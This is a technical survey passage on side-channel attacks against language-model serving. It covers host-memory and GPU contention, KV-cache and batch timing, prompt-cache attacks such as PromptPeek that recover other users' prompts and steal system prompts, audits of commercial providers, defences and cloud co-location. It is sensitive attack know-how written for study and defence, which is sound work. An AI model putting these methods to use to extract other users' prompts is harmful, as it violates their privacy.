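A model that doesn't fit on the GPU produces more traffic. Operators with limited budgets sometimes keep part of the weights in host memory and send them to the GPU as needed, which is called offloading. Others move older parts of the KV cache to host memory to make room for new requests. Song and colleagues tested both arrangements in their November 2026 study of host memory.

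### Two GPUs and one memory controller

Song and colleagues ran their first experiments on a workstation with one Intel CPU and two RTX 6000 Ada GPUs. The GPUs had no NVLink connection, and each used its own PCIe port. The observer used one GPU to read host memory and timed those reads while the victim used the other GPU.

A GPU can read and write host memory without the CPU copying the data, a method called direct memory access (DMA). To stop a device from reaching memory it isn't allowed to use, the server passes the device's requests through an input/output memory management unit (IOMMU). The IOMMU translates the addresses the device uses into physical ones and keeps recent translations in a small cache. If a translation isn't in the cache, the IOMMU looks it up in tables in host memory. This lookup, called a page-table walk, can take several memory reads.

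Each GPU on the workstation had a separate IOMMU with its own cache of translations, so neither GPU could displace the other's entries. But both sets of tables and both GPUs' data were in host memory behind the same memory controller. Song and colleagues propose that the leak works as follows:

1. The victim's GPU writes data to many different pages of host memory.
2. Its IOMMU runs out of stored translations and reads its tables in host memory to find new ones.
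3. The writes and the table reads both pass through the memory controller.
4. The observer's reads, which need the same controller, take longer.

This is why the number of pages matters as well as the amount of data. Suppose a victim writes 4 GB per second and the IOMMU uses 4 KB pages, so the victim writes about a million pages' worth of data every second. If it keeps reusing the same 1 MB of memory, it writes to just 256 pages, and the IOMMU can probably cache all the translations it needs. If it spreads the writes over 256 MB, it writes to about 65,000 pages, and the IOMMU has to keep looking up translations, which produces many more memory reads for the same amount of data.

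The measurements fit this account. At a constant 4 GB per second, writes spread over many pages delayed the observer's reads by about 80 nanoseconds, while writes to a small area did not delay them. The delay grew with the size of the area up to about 24 MB and then levelled off. When the victim used very little memory, no transfer speed the researchers tried produced a measurable signal.

Bandwidth still matters once the victim uses enough pages. For every additional gigabyte per second, the delay rose by about 1 nanosecond when the victim's data covered 8 MB and by 3.8 nanoseconds when it covered 128 MB. Song and colleagues summarise the relationship as

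signal ≈ k × bandwidth × f(footprint),

where the footprint is the amount of distinct memory the victim touches, f rises from near zero to a maximum, and k is a constant. Their abstract describes the signal as following the number of pages "rather than its throughput", which is too strong. Both have to be large enough before an observer can detect anything.

### What the control experiments show

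The delay could also have come from other shared parts, such as the GPU driver, power supply or PCIe hardware, so Song and colleagues ran several tests to find the source. They saw almost no signal from a victim that only computed or from a program that kept the driver busy. But a CPU program slowed the observer's reads by up to 210 nanoseconds once its data no longer fitted in the CPU's 82.5 MB cache and it had to use host memory. The contention therefore had to be in the host's memory system, not inside either GPU.

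They then switched the workstation's IOMMU off and on again. In a separate test on a server with two CPUs, each with its own memory controller, they compared a victim using the same controller as the observer with a victim using the other one.

| Condition | Change in the observer's read time |
|---|---|
| IOMMU on (two runs) | +70 to +79 ns |
| IOMMU off | −0.5 ns |
| Same memory controller, observer on first CPU | +336 ns |
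| Different memory controller, observer on first CPU | +0.3 ns |
| Same memory controller, observer on second CPU | +381 ns |
| Different memory controller, observer on second CPU | +0.3 ns |

The signal disappeared when the researchers turned the IOMMU off and came back when they turned it on again, so drift is an unlikely explanation. The observer's idle read time also fell by 116 nanoseconds while the IOMMU was off, which confirmed that the setting had taken effect. But turning off the IOMMU changes other things, including the physical addresses that the GPUs use, and the researchers did not observe page-table walks directly. They couldn't repeat the test on the other two machines they used because they did not administer them.

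The test with two CPUs gives clearer evidence of where the contention happens. The same victim GPU caused a large delay when the observer shared its memory controller and almost none when the observer used the other one. Two tenants on one server are therefore exposed to each other through this channel only if their data passes through the same controller.

Only writes from the GPU to host memory produced the strong signal. When the victim's GPU read from host memory, the delay stayed within 3 nanoseconds of the baseline, however many pages it used. The IOMMU must translate addresses for reads too, so page-table walks alone don't explain the difference.

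The channel worked between separate processes, between containers and between different users on one operating system. An observer running as a different user from the victim reached an AUC of 0.955, compared with 0.960 for one running as the same user. Song and colleagues did not test the channel between tenants in separate virtual machines, which clouds commonly use to rent out whole GPUs.

### Output length and refusals

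On the two-CPU server, the victim ran language models with part of their weights in host memory. Most of the traffic is the GPU reading weights, which does not help the observer. On the workstation, for instance, a model read about 8 GB per second from host memory but wrote back only about 1 GB per second, mainly intermediate results and KV cache data. Song and colleagues attribute the signal to these writes, which explains why the delay on the workstation was only about 6 nanoseconds.

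The observer estimated the length of each response from how long the reads stayed slow. When the detector separated the requests correctly, the rank correlation of about 0.99 described earlier was similar across models and serving software. It ranged from 0.95 to 0.998 across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and was 0.997 for Mistral-7B and 0.959 for Llama-3.1-8B. It was 0.996 with SGLang, a different serving program that also kept weights in host memory.

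But those figures leave out the runs in which the detector failed. It succeeded in only six of nine runs on the larger models, and the correlation was lower when the model could stop by itself.

The observer also needed other work to be loading the host's memory, since the attack failed on an otherwise idle machine. An observer can create this load, which in one test raised the number of detected time windows from none to all thirty. But this takes considerable resources, and an operator could notice it.

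Refusals were harder to infer than length, and the results varied from one model to the next.

| Model | Result on fresh runs |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Balanced accuracy of 95.5% on one run |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 65% and 82% on two runs; the detector failed on a third |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters | No better than guessing on one run; the detector failed on two |
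| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | No signal on three runs, because the model refused only 2 of 22 forbidden prompts |

Llama's answers took 90 to 120 seconds longer than its refusals. The failures to tell them apart show that even a difference this large isn't enough if the observer can't reliably find where each response starts and ends. The accuracy figures are also uncertain because there were so few runs per model.

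These models were slow because they had to fetch weights from host memory. The SGLang model produced only about three tokens per second, which few operators would accept for a chat service. The results apply most directly to tenants who run large models on cheap hardware or process requests in the background.

### A production system that did not leak

Song and colleagues then tested an arrangement closer to a commercial service. They ran a model with 7 billion parameters on vLLM and used LMCache, a program that stores KV cache data outside the GPU, to move that data to host memory. They tried four configurations to make it leak:

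| Configuration | AUC for telling active from idle |
|---|---|
| Most prompts already in the cache | 0.497 |
| No prompts in the cache, so the server wrote more data | 0.495 |
| A continuous batch of 48 requests | 0.495 |
| A small storage area that forced constant replacement | 0.496 |

All four scores are at chance level, so the observer learned nothing about when the model was working. The observer could also barely tell whether a request's prompt was already cached (AUC 0.522).

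The batch of 48 requests wrote data at up to 8.47 GB per second, a rate at which artificial traffic had leaked clearly. But it reached this rate only in bursts of about 16 milliseconds between computing steps, and most of the time it wrote almost nothing. In a test with artificial traffic, a continuous stream of 50 GB per second gave an AUC of 0.85. When the victim sent data at the same speed but in bursts only 16% of the time, the AUC fell to 0.54.

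The bursty traffic in this comparison also averaged only 8 GB per second, so the comparison does not prove that the bursts themselves prevent the leak. When Song and colleagues compared continuous and intermittent traffic at that same average, the AUC was 0.57 for continuous traffic and 0.54 for intermittent traffic, a small difference based on ten measurements each. The victim's average data rate probably matters more than how evenly it sends the data.

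They therefore varied both the average rate and the share of time that the victim was sending. They found no detectable signal below an average of about 2 GB per second, probably because such a small flow of data occupies the memory controller so rarely that the observer's reads hardly ever have to wait. Above that level, the delay increased with both the rate and the share of time spent sending. At an average of 8 GB per second, for example, it rose from 2.2 nanoseconds when the victim was sending 25% of the time to 4.5 nanoseconds when it was sending continuously. Several tenants using the production system at once also stayed below 2 GB per second. Four copies together averaged only about 0.85 GB per second, and the observer could not detect them.

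The detection floor varies between machines. The researchers measured it in a single run, with 15 or 16 pairs of readings per setting, and present it as indicative. On the workstation, they detected a 1.5-billion-parameter model writing less than 1 GB per second. Operators shouldn't assume that traffic below 2 GB per second is safe without testing their own servers.

The 32-layer model described at the start stores about 131 KB of keys and values for each token, so a server that copied all new KV cache data to host memory would have to process about 15,000 new tokens per second to average 2 GB per second. A single lightly used GPU would stay well below this, but a server with several GPUs and many long prompts might not. Song and colleagues say that, besides offloaded weights, saving copies of a model during training or splitting a model across GPUs in a way that sends data through host memory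 could also produce enough sustained traffic.

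## Leakage through shared serving software

Anyone with an account on a model service can measure other customers' activity by sending ordinary prompts and timing the replies, because the server processes everyone's requests together.

### How requests delay one another

Requests in a batch share each step, so their delays depend on how long a step takes. A simple model is

step time = c + p × P + s × N.

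Here c is a fixed overhead, P is the number of prompt tokens the server processes in that step, and N is the number of active sequences, meaning requests already generating text. Each active sequence normally gets one token per step, so the step time is also every user's inter-token latency.

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimates best-case speeds for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, which give rough values for the timing model. Processing one prompt token (p) takes about 0.045 milliseconds. Reading the 14 GB of weights from GPU memory takes about 9 milliseconds, so the fixed cost is roughly 10 milliseconds with overhead. Reading the stored keys and values for one earlier token takes about 0.35 microseconds. A sequence of 1,000 tokens therefore adds 0.35 milliseconds per step, or about 0.4 with the arithmetic for its new token.

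Suppose 20 users are each generating text from sequences of this length, so a step takes 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 18 milliseconds. A neighbour then submits an 8,000-token prompt, which adds 8,000 × 0.045 = 360 milliseconds of work. The table compares a server that processes the prompt in one step with one that uses chunked prefill and accepts at most 512 prompt tokens per step.

| | Whole prompt in one step | Chunks of 512 tokens |
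|---|---|---|
| Steps that slow down | 1 | 16 |
| Inter-token latency during those steps | 378 ms | About 41 ms |
| Total delay for each other user | 360 ms | 360 ms |
| Time to process the neighbour's prompt | 378 ms | 648 ms |

Chunked prefill turns a visible freeze into a mild slowdown and makes the neighbour's request take longer, but it doesn't hide the prompt's length. The other users lose 360 milliseconds either way, so an observer who knows p can divide the lost time by p to estimate the length. The estimate would be much rougher on a real server, since several prompts may arrive together and GPUs rarely reach their best-case speed.

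The neighbour also slows everyone down for as long as the server is writing the neighbour's reply. At every step the server has to read the 8,000 stored tokens, which adds about 2.8 milliseconds and raises latency from 18 to about 21 milliseconds.

Requests also compete for space in the KV cache. According to *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), vLLM 0.11.2 by default kept all customers' blocks in one pool with no limit per customer and admitted requests in order of arrival. If the first request in the queue needs 500 blocks and only 400 are free, a request behind it that needs only two also has to wait. When running requests use up the pool, vLLM evicts the one it admitted most recently, so that user's reply stalls partway through.

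SGLang counts up to 4,096 future output tokens against its memory budget for every request it admits, so requests can queue while some memory is still free.

### Reading the server's memory load

Wang and colleagues first tested how much one customer's long replies slowed other customers' requests. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model on vLLM and made half to three-quarters of the requests produce extremely long output. Other users' time to first token rose by only 3% to 5.7%, because continuous batching lets short requests join and leave the batch while long ones are still running. But the time for each later token rose by about 7%.

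Profiling showed why. The kernel that performs the attention calculation took longer as the KV cache filled, while kernels that do not read the cache took the same time as before. They express this as

step time ≈ a × F / B + b,

where F is the total number of tokens that running requests hold in the KV cache, a is the number of bytes stored per token, B is the GPU's memory bandwidth, and b covers everything else. This is the earlier model with the active sequences weighted by their length. An ordinary user can time their own tokens and estimate F, which includes everybody else's conversations.

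KV-cache use explained 65% of the variation in inter-token latency when the server handled one request at a time, 96% with four requests and 98% with sixteen. These tests never filled more than about 9% of the cache, and most of the correlation came from differences between broad levels of use, so an observer can distinguish a quiet server from a busy one more reliably than they can detect a small change in cache use.

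They then trained a classifier to sort the server's memory use into ten levels from a series of token timings:

| Setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Laboratory server, 8-billion-parameter model | 87.0% |
| Production service, one copy of a 235-billion-parameter model | 77.1% |
| Production service, requests spread over two copies, no retraining | 68.1% |

An industry partner gave the researchers access to the production service, which they observed without trying to disturb anyone. They trained on the true memory use from internal records. An outsider would have to rent the same type of GPU, run the same model and train on that copy, and would probably do somewhat worse.

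The estimate covers all customers together, so it doesn't show who is using the memory or what they are asking. In a denial-of-service test on their own server, Wang and colleagues raised other users' average time to first token from 0.15 to 11.05 seconds for one model and from 0.13 to 97.83 seconds for another.

In one unusual configuration, sharing a batch can leak text through the model's outputs rather than through delay. Some servers save work by rounding the numbers inside a model to fewer bits, which is called quantisation. If the server chooses the rounding scale from all the requests in a batch, one user's input slightly changes another user's output. *Quantamination* (2026) reports using this effect to recover a neighbour's tokens with 99.6% to 100% accuracy. The observer had to be in the same batch and see the probability the model gave to its most likely token. Choosing the scale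 separately for each token removes the leak, and many serving programs already do this.

### Recovering prompts from reused work

Prefix caching creates a reuse channel that lets an observer check a guess about the beginning of someone else's prompt, usually by seeing whether the first token arrives quickly.

*I Know What You Asked*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, describes PromptPeek, an attack that recovers another user's prompt from the order in which responses arrive, without measuring time. SGLang's default scheduler sorts waiting requests by how much of their opening is already in the cache and serves the longest match first. A match that is longer by a single token is enough to move a request forward. PromptPeek submits several guesses for the next token of a prompt, and the correct one comes back before the wrong ones. Repeating this recovers the prompt one token at a time. A language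 model on the observer's own computer suggests likely guesses.

They tested it on an A100 running Llama2-13B, with three sets of prompts and different amounts of prior knowledge.

| What the observer already knew | Prompts recovered fully or partly | Average share of the text recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The template, but not what the user filled in | 99% | 99% |
| The user's input and the model's reply, but not the template | 98% | 91% |
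| Nothing | 95% | 81% |

The 95% includes many partial recoveries. With no prior knowledge, the attack fully recovered 899 of 1,000 simple instructions but only 56 of 180 templates from an online prompt marketplace, which contained emojis, typos and odd formatting. More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but unusual words took far more. The first part of "Frankish" needed 4,093 guesses without context and 24 with it. An observer who knows the template needs far fewer guesses. In one health-advice prompt, the observer recovered a user's gender, age, weight and height with 60 guesses.

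These tests had a single victim and no other customers. When Wu and colleagues simulated a busier service, the length of text they could recover stayed roughly constant up to about 200 users and then fell, because new prompts pushed the victim's prompts out of memory. Each simulated user sent only 40 requests every three hours, so 200 users together sent less than one request per second. The observer also can't choose a victim and, unless the prompt names the person who sent it, learns only that someone sent the text.

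Song, Pang and colleagues used time to first token instead, so their attack doesn't depend on how the scheduler orders its queue. On a 70-billion-parameter model, a single comparison recognised 88% of cached tokens and wrongly flagged 10% of uncached ones. Repeating the measurement raised the first rate to 99% and cut the second to 0.3%.

The attack stole system prompts from a chatbot that the researchers had built on SGLang. The attacker was on the same local network, could send requests directly to the model server, and had trained a word predictor on a large public collection of similar system prompts. The method guessed tokens with 89% accuracy and needed about 111 queries for each token it recovered. Even on the 100 of 200 prompts where it did best, it recovered only 11.58 tokens on average, with a maximum of 81. The search stops at the first token it fails to guess because the cache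 only matches text from the beginning.

The same study covers semantic caches, which store whole answers and return them when a new question has a similar meaning. A stored answer arrives in milliseconds while a new one can take seconds, so the difference is much easier to measure than the one from a prefix match. The observer also doesn't need the exact wording. Song, Pang and colleagues tested whether an observer could learn that a particular person had asked about a particular illness. With five requests, the observer detected 95.4% of such questions, with an average false-alarm rate of 5.6%. That average includes questions on unrelated subjects. For questions about a different illness, where false alarms matter most, the rate was high, at 15.2%.

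They also built a document-summary service on DeepSeek's public API that sent all users' requests through one developer account. An observer with a copy of a document could tell with 89% accuracy, and a false-alarm rate of 5%, whether another user had uploaded it. Keeping a separate cache for each account would not have prevented this, because the provider saw only one customer.

The timing signal weakens when a server is busy. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured it on a live vLLM server with real users. Cohen's d, the difference between the average times for cached and uncached prompts divided by the spread of the timings, fell from 0.78 to 0.21 when two artificial clients started sending requests continuously. Adding more clients made no clear further difference. The AUC for one measurement was 0.65 with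 ordinary traffic and 0.53, close to guessing, when artificial requests overlapped about 61% of the measurement. Tests on SGLang were inconclusive.

Contention from other customers partly hides the reuse channel. PromptPeek is less sensitive to this noise because it relies on the order of replies, and it works only when requests are queued. Heavy traffic defeats it mainly by evicting the cached text it is trying to detect.

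### Audits of commercial services

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. They distinguished between per-user caches, per-organisation caches, and global caches shared by all customers.

The researchers sent a random 5,000-token prompt from one account, then a prompt with the same first 95% from another. They compared response times for the second prompt with those for new random prompts, and reported caching only if a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests. Prompts this long make the time saved by caching unusually easy to detect.

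The researchers detected caching at eight providers and global sharing at seven: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. For Azure and OpenAI, the global cache belonged to an embedding model, which converts text into numbers for search. OpenAI's chat model and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation. The researchers used only their own accounts, so the audit shows that one customer could detect another's cached prompt, but not that anyone had recovered a real customer's text.

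Gu, Li and colleagues also inferred from their audit that OpenAI's embedding model has a decoder-only design, which OpenAI had not made public. The audit showed that the server reused computation between prompts that started the same way but ended differently, which is possible only if the model processes each token without using later ones.

Failing to detect a cache doesn't prove that none exists. The audit did not detect DeepSeek's prompt caching, which the company had already announced and which Song, Pang and colleagues had detected in August 2024. They found signs of caching in seven of 11 services by repeating identical requests. This method shows that a service caches prompts, but not that different customers share the cache.

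Both sets of results are now out of date. In October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues told the providers what they had found, and at least five made changes, such as ending global sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. Neither study detected caching in Google's Gemini, but *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Guarnieri and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini had adopted it by 2026. It also cites OpenAI's documentation as limiting reuse to prompts of more than 1,024 tokens, which would rule out guessing a short prompt one word at a time from its beginning.

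### Closing the reuse channel

The simplest defence is a separate cache for each user. This stops all reuse between users, but the effect on performance depends on how much their prompts have in common. Pennas and colleagues compared separate caches with unrestricted sharing on vLLM, using five sets of 1,000 requests from ten users. When users only repeated their own earlier prompts, separate caches did not reduce performance. When all the repetition was between different users, a server with separate caches could not reuse anything. They cite earlier research that found up to 30% of requests in public chat datasets reuse text from another user.

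A separate cache for each organisation recovers some of that benefit. Gu, Li and colleagues consider the remaining risk small because the organisation controls who its members are, although an employee might still learn what a chief executive had asked.

Operators can separate customers' caches by changing the labels on stored blocks. The server identifies each block by a hash, a short code computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) adds a salt, a value derived from a secret key and the customer's identity, to this calculation, so customers who send the same text get different hashes and cannot match each other's blocks. Because each hash depends on the previous one, a salt at the start of a prompt separates everything after it, including a template that thousands of customers share. The paper estimates that adding the salt where prompts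 begin to differ keeps 93% of the caching benefit, but this protects private information only if all of it comes after that point.

Other defences allow sharing by default and restrict it only for sensitive text. SafeKV uses rules and language models to identify sensitive prompts, and keeps them out of the shared part of the cache. According to Abu Bakar, its developers report that it stops more than 94% of attacks on average. On a 235-billion-parameter model, it reduced the extra time to first token from 50.41% to 11.74%. However, it does not protect sensitive prompts that it fails to identify.

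CacheSolidarity, a system by Pennas and colleagues, records which customer created each cached block, without analysing what the text means. Suppose a clinic sends a standard template followed by a patient's name, and another customer then sends the same template with a different name. The server lets the second customer reuse the template but flags the last block the two prompts share. From then on, only the clinic can reuse what follows that block in its own prompt. Anyone else who guesses names gets a slow response, even when the guess is right.

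It was within roughly 5% to 10% of the speed of unrestricted sharing on average. Compared with separate caches, it had up to 70% more reuse and up to 30% lower latency. The checks added 0.007 milliseconds per request. The tests ran at one request per second on a single GPU, so they don't show how it performs under heavy traffic.

Pennas and colleagues describe two gaps in the protection. The first block of a prompt has no earlier block for the server to flag, and an observer whose first guess is correct succeeds before any flag exists. The second gap matters most for secrets with few possible values, since a first guess between two diagnoses is right half the time.

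An optional feature also turns the protection off when cached and uncached responses take about the same time, which usually happens under heavy load. That makes sense against timing attacks, but PromptPeek uses the order of replies, so the feature would be risky on a server that sorts its queue by cached text.

A cheaper option is to share text only in larger pieces, so an observer has to guess several tokens at once. Song, Pang and colleagues simulated this:

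| Smallest piece the server shares | Tokens recovered | Queries per token, including failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 91.5% | 215 |
| 2 tokens | 81.0% | 287 |
| 3 tokens | 67.5% | 337 |
| 4 tokens | 49.0% | 471 |

This slows the attack but does not stop it, partly because larger pieces also produce a clearer timing difference. vLLM's 16-token blocks already make guessing harder than in any of these tests, unless the observer knows most of the template.

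*Mirage* (2026) describes the newest approach, which keeps even sensitive text in the shared cache. The system detects when the same prompt opening is followed by many different continuations, the pattern that guessing produces, and then disguises the timing of responses. It therefore doesn't have to recompute text for ordinary users, but the protection depends on recognising the attack.

### What these defences leave open

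All these measures restrict or disguise reuse, but customers still share the batch, the queue and the pool of KV-cache memory. Separate caches can increase contention. If 100 customers use the same 2,000-token system prompt, a shared cache stores it once, while separate caches may hold 100 copies. For the 7-billion-parameter model in the step-time example, which stores about 524 KB per token, this would raise the memory needed from about 1 GB to about 105 GB. The server must also compute each copy, which slows everyone's steps.

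Reducing contention requires changes to scheduling. With fair queuing, the server prioritises customers for whom it has done less work, so one customer's backlog delays the others less. The server can also let small requests go ahead of one that doesn't yet fit in memory, or limit how much of the KV cache each customer may hold. Wang and colleagues expect the first two measures to remove most of the delay in the queue, but not the slowdown during generation, since running requests still share memory bandwidth. Limiting KV-cache use would reduce that slowdown, but only if the limit covers all of a customer's accounts combined.

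They did not measure the drawbacks of these changes, though they warn that enforcing fairness aggressively can starve customers with legitimately long prompts. *CacheSolidarity* describes a trade-off between security and reuse, whereas these changes trade some customers' waiting times against others'.

Some schedulers try to reduce waiting by predicting which replies will be short and serving those first. *Jumping the Line* (Dai, Shahout and Sharif, 2026) showed that users can manipulate these predictions by adding text to their prompts. The added text reduced the predicted length by up to 83.4%, and the altered requests finished up to 1.53 times faster on average, while other users' requests were delayed. Grouping predictions into broad ranges reduced both the advantage and the delay to others.

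Operators can also make the delays harder to see. Wang and colleagues' method needs the arrival time of each token, so it loses its signal if the provider holds tokens back before sending them. *Whisper Leak* (2025), a study of eavesdropping on encrypted traffic, reports that Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already send tokens in groups, probably to reduce network traffic rather than for security. Small groups of a fixed size would hide individual steps but not their average length, because a group of five tokens would still arrive every five steps. That average would probably be enough for an observer who only wants to know how busy the server is.

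## How practical the attacks are in real clouds

In nearly all of the hardware experiments, the researchers controlled both the observer and the victim and knew that the two shared equipment. An observer in a public cloud first has to get onto the victim's GPU or server. Other customers' work adds noise, and the observer also needs profiles recorded under similar conditions.

### Products that share a GPU between customers

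Jin and colleagues report that cloud providers at first rented out only whole GPUs. Customers can now rent part of a GPU as a vGPU virtual machine in Azure's NVadsA10 v5 series, Alibaba Cloud's sgn and vgn families, Tencent Cloud's GNV4v series and Vultr's shared GPU plans. Azure offered its series in five regions in 2022 and in 48 by 2025, which Jin and colleagues take as a sign of strong demand. They also measured how much turn lengths varied on rented machines and concluded that Azure and Vultr use the default best-effort policy, under which a neighbour's turn lengths reveal the most.

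People typically use these machines for virtual desktops, games and graphics software. A vGPU machine on an A10 usually has too little memory for an uncompressed 7-billion-parameter model, so only smaller or compressed models fit.

Some providers, such as Puzl Cloud, rent MIG instances of one GPU to different accounts. AWS's advice on time slicing concerns a customer's own cluster, where the programs sharing a GPU usually belong to one organisation.

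Customers of model marketplaces and APIs also share GPUs, but they only send prompts, so they can learn about each other only through the serving software. Kim and colleagues found that a web page can't carry out their time-slicing attack through JavaScript, so the observer needs an account that can run ordinary GPU programs.

### Getting onto the victim's hardware

Jin and colleagues assume that the observer already shares a GPU with the victim, and most other GPU studies do the same. The evidence on whether an observer can arrange this comes from ordinary servers.

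In 2009, Ristenpart and colleagues got their virtual machines onto the same server as a target on Amazon's cloud by launching many of them or by timing the launches. Later researchers found this harder because data centres grew and providers moved customers onto private virtual networks, which blocked the network measurements that had revealed who shared a server.

Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Everywhere All at Once*, found another way on Google Cloud Run, a serverless platform where customers upload code and the provider decides which servers run it. The researchers could recognise a physical server by its processor model and last start-up time. They also noticed that Cloud Run spreads a function over many servers when demand for it rises suddenly.

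They used this behaviour to occupy 904 servers at once, for about $23, in a data centre where they had seen at least 1,702. In three US data centres, they always shared a server with at least one copy of the victim's program, and they reached between 61% and 100% of the copies.

An observer doesn't need to occupy every server, because a busy service runs several copies. With 904 of 1,702 servers, the observer holds about 53% of them. If the victim ran five copies on servers chosen at random, the chance of meeting at least one would be

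1 − (1 − 0.53)⁵ ≈ 98%.

Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Bit of a Close Talker*, did the same on Microsoft's Azure Functions. They shared a server with the victim in all five attempts and spent less than $25. They also simulated several ways of assigning work to servers. Predictable methods, such as sending functions that need the same software package to the same server, helped an attacker who knew what the victim used. Random placement didn't prevent the attack, because an attacker could launch more functions.

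Sharing a server with the victim was enough for a full attack on a CPU. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (2024), by the team that had studied Cloud Run placement, describes an attack on a program there that produced digital signatures with a vulnerable method. Each signature uses a secret one-time number, and an attacker who learns enough of its bits can work out the signing key. The attack recovered a median of 81% of the bits in 19 seconds on average, despite noise from other customers.

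It is uncertain how far the Cloud Run results apply to GPUs. Occupying hundreds of servers was cheap there because the platform charges little or nothing for idle functions, whereas GPU virtual machines are billed by the hour. A serverless GPU service with similar prices might be easier to search. In their NVLink study, Zhang and colleagues cite the Cloud Run work to support their assumption that an attacker can reach the victim's machine, but Cloud Run containers are much smaller and more numerous than machines with several linked GPUs.

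### Noise from other tenants

Jin and colleagues expect GPU side channels to be less noisy than CPU ones in real clouds, because providers put far fewer customers on a GPU than on a CPU, and customers often give up their GPU machines as soon as a job ends to avoid the hourly charge. On an A10, which has 24 GB of memory, slices of 4 to 12 GB give an observer between one and five neighbours. The argument about noise is reasonable, but having few neighbours also makes it less likely that one of them is the intended victim.

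The memory-barrier channel that Gu and colleagues built between MIG instances lost about half its capacity when two programs from other tenants ran at the same time. A single program launching 3,000 kernels per second cut the capacity by 38%.

A real language model might interfere more than these test programs did. GPT-Neo 1.3B launched about 19,000 kernels per response, and every model that Gu and colleagues tested finished a response within three seconds, so GPT-Neo probably launched more than 6,000 kernels per second. An observer beside two busy language models would then face more than twice the interference in the test.

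Noise also affects attacks that identify a model by name. Background programs lowered Kim and colleagues' average score by about 21 points, to 73.74% across all their noisy tests. Nazaraliyev and colleagues built one of their covert channels on Grace Hopper using delays in NVIDIA's driver, but it worked in only about half of their runs because they couldn't control how busy the driver was.

### Why a batch hides whose request is whose

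Suppose a server starts four requests together, and the replies are 40, 120, 300 and 310 tokens long. The GPU processes all four with the same kernels at every step, so an observer outside the server sees a single stream of activity that changes each time a reply ends. The observer may be able to list the four lengths, but nothing in the signal links a length to a customer, so all 24 ways of matching lengths to customers fit equally well.

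With continuous batching, even the list becomes ambiguous because requests start at different times. Suppose two requests begin at steps 0 and 50, and replies end at steps 100 and 200. The replies could be 100 and 150 tokens long, or 200 and 50. The total is 250 either way, because it is the sum of the end steps minus the sum of the start steps. The observer can still measure how much text the server produced, but not how long each reply was.

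Gu and colleagues accept this limit but argue that customers are more likely to use MIG for light loads, where the server handles one request at a time. This is plausible for a model with a single user, who usually waits for one reply before sending the next prompt.

It is less convincing for a public service, even a quiet one. Alibaba's unpopular models received about 0.037 requests per second each, and a request took about 17 seconds. If requests arrive at random, one runs alone only when no other starts in the 17 seconds before it or the 17 seconds after it, which has a probability of

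e^(−2 × 0.037 × 17) ≈ 0.28.

More than 70% of requests would therefore overlap with another. Song and colleagues' host-memory detector needs gaps between requests, so it would probably fail on most of the overlapping ones.

### What the observer has to know beforehand

The classifiers that identified a victim's model chose from only 20 candidates. Alibaba's marketplace alone had 779 models, so an observer there would need a much longer list or a reliable way to recognise an unfamiliar model.

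An observer can download popular open models and profile them on a rented GPU of the same type, so they can realistically list the likely candidates for many victims. A private model is harder to profile, but if a company has only retrained a public model, the kernels probably run in the same pattern as the original's, and the observer could still identify the original.

Profiles also lose accuracy on a different machine, as the Grace Hopper tests showed. An observer has to calibrate separately for each model to measure output lengths.

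The table compares the channels by these conditions. The last row is a reuse channel, and the others depend on contention.

| What is shared | What researchers inferred | Main condition | Result on production systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns on the GPU (time slicing) | Which image network was training; which of two instructions an agent followed | Profiles of the exact candidates | None |
| TLB between vGPU machines | Websites; a hidden opponent in a game | Two customers on the same GPU | No test on an AI model |
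| L2 cache without partitions | Web pages; keystrokes | Light, varied activity | No test on a language model |
| TLB between MIG instances (Ampere) | Which machine-learning framework was starting | Watching during start-up | Covert channel only, on Puzl Cloud |
| Memory barriers between MIG instances (Hopper) | Model name; output length | One request at a time for length | None |
| Page migration between MIG instances (Grace Hopper) | Model name; number of tokens | Containers that share one driver | None |
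| NVLink | Which program was running; which 3D character it drew | Access to linked GPUs, or an old driver | No test on a language model |
| PCIe link or switch | Websites; which network was training | A victim that moves a lot of data | Web pages on Alibaba Cloud |
| Host memory controller | Output length; refusals | Sustained writes and gaps between requests | vLLM with LMCache did not leak |
| Batch and KV-cache memory | How full the server's memory was | Profiles of the same model on the same GPU | 77.1% accuracy on a live service |
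| Prompt cache | Whether someone had sent a prompt; sometimes its text | A cache that customers share | Sharing between customers at seven providers in 2024 |

The last two rows show the two clearest production results for AI services, and both come from serving software. An attacker who is a customer of the same model service as the victim doesn't have to search for the victim's server, because the provider sends both customers' requests to the same system. However, a large provider runs many copies of a model, so the two customers may still use different ones.

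The hardware attacks reveal more about individual requests than the memory-load measurement does, but the researchers arranged the conditions. Zhao and colleagues have both placed an attacker alongside a victim and stolen a secret from it on a public CPU cloud. None of these GPU studies has found another customer's AI model in a public cloud and then inferred something about it.

### How vendors responded

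NVIDIA lifted its embargo on Jin and colleagues' vGPU findings on 21 March 2025, after deciding that the issue was "not a bug". It added that newer GPU architectures would isolate the TLB better, but that doesn't help customers on existing A10 machines.

Gu and colleagues reported the memory-barrier leak to NVIDIA on 30 June 2025. NVIDIA asked for a three-month embargo on 25 July and lifted it on 13 October. The leak appeared with every driver the researchers tested, from August 2024 to July 2025. The newest driver came out weeks after their report, so the tests don't show whether NVIDIA changed anything later. The researchers also informed AMD, whose MI300X has a similar partitioning feature, but they had no AMD GPU to test.

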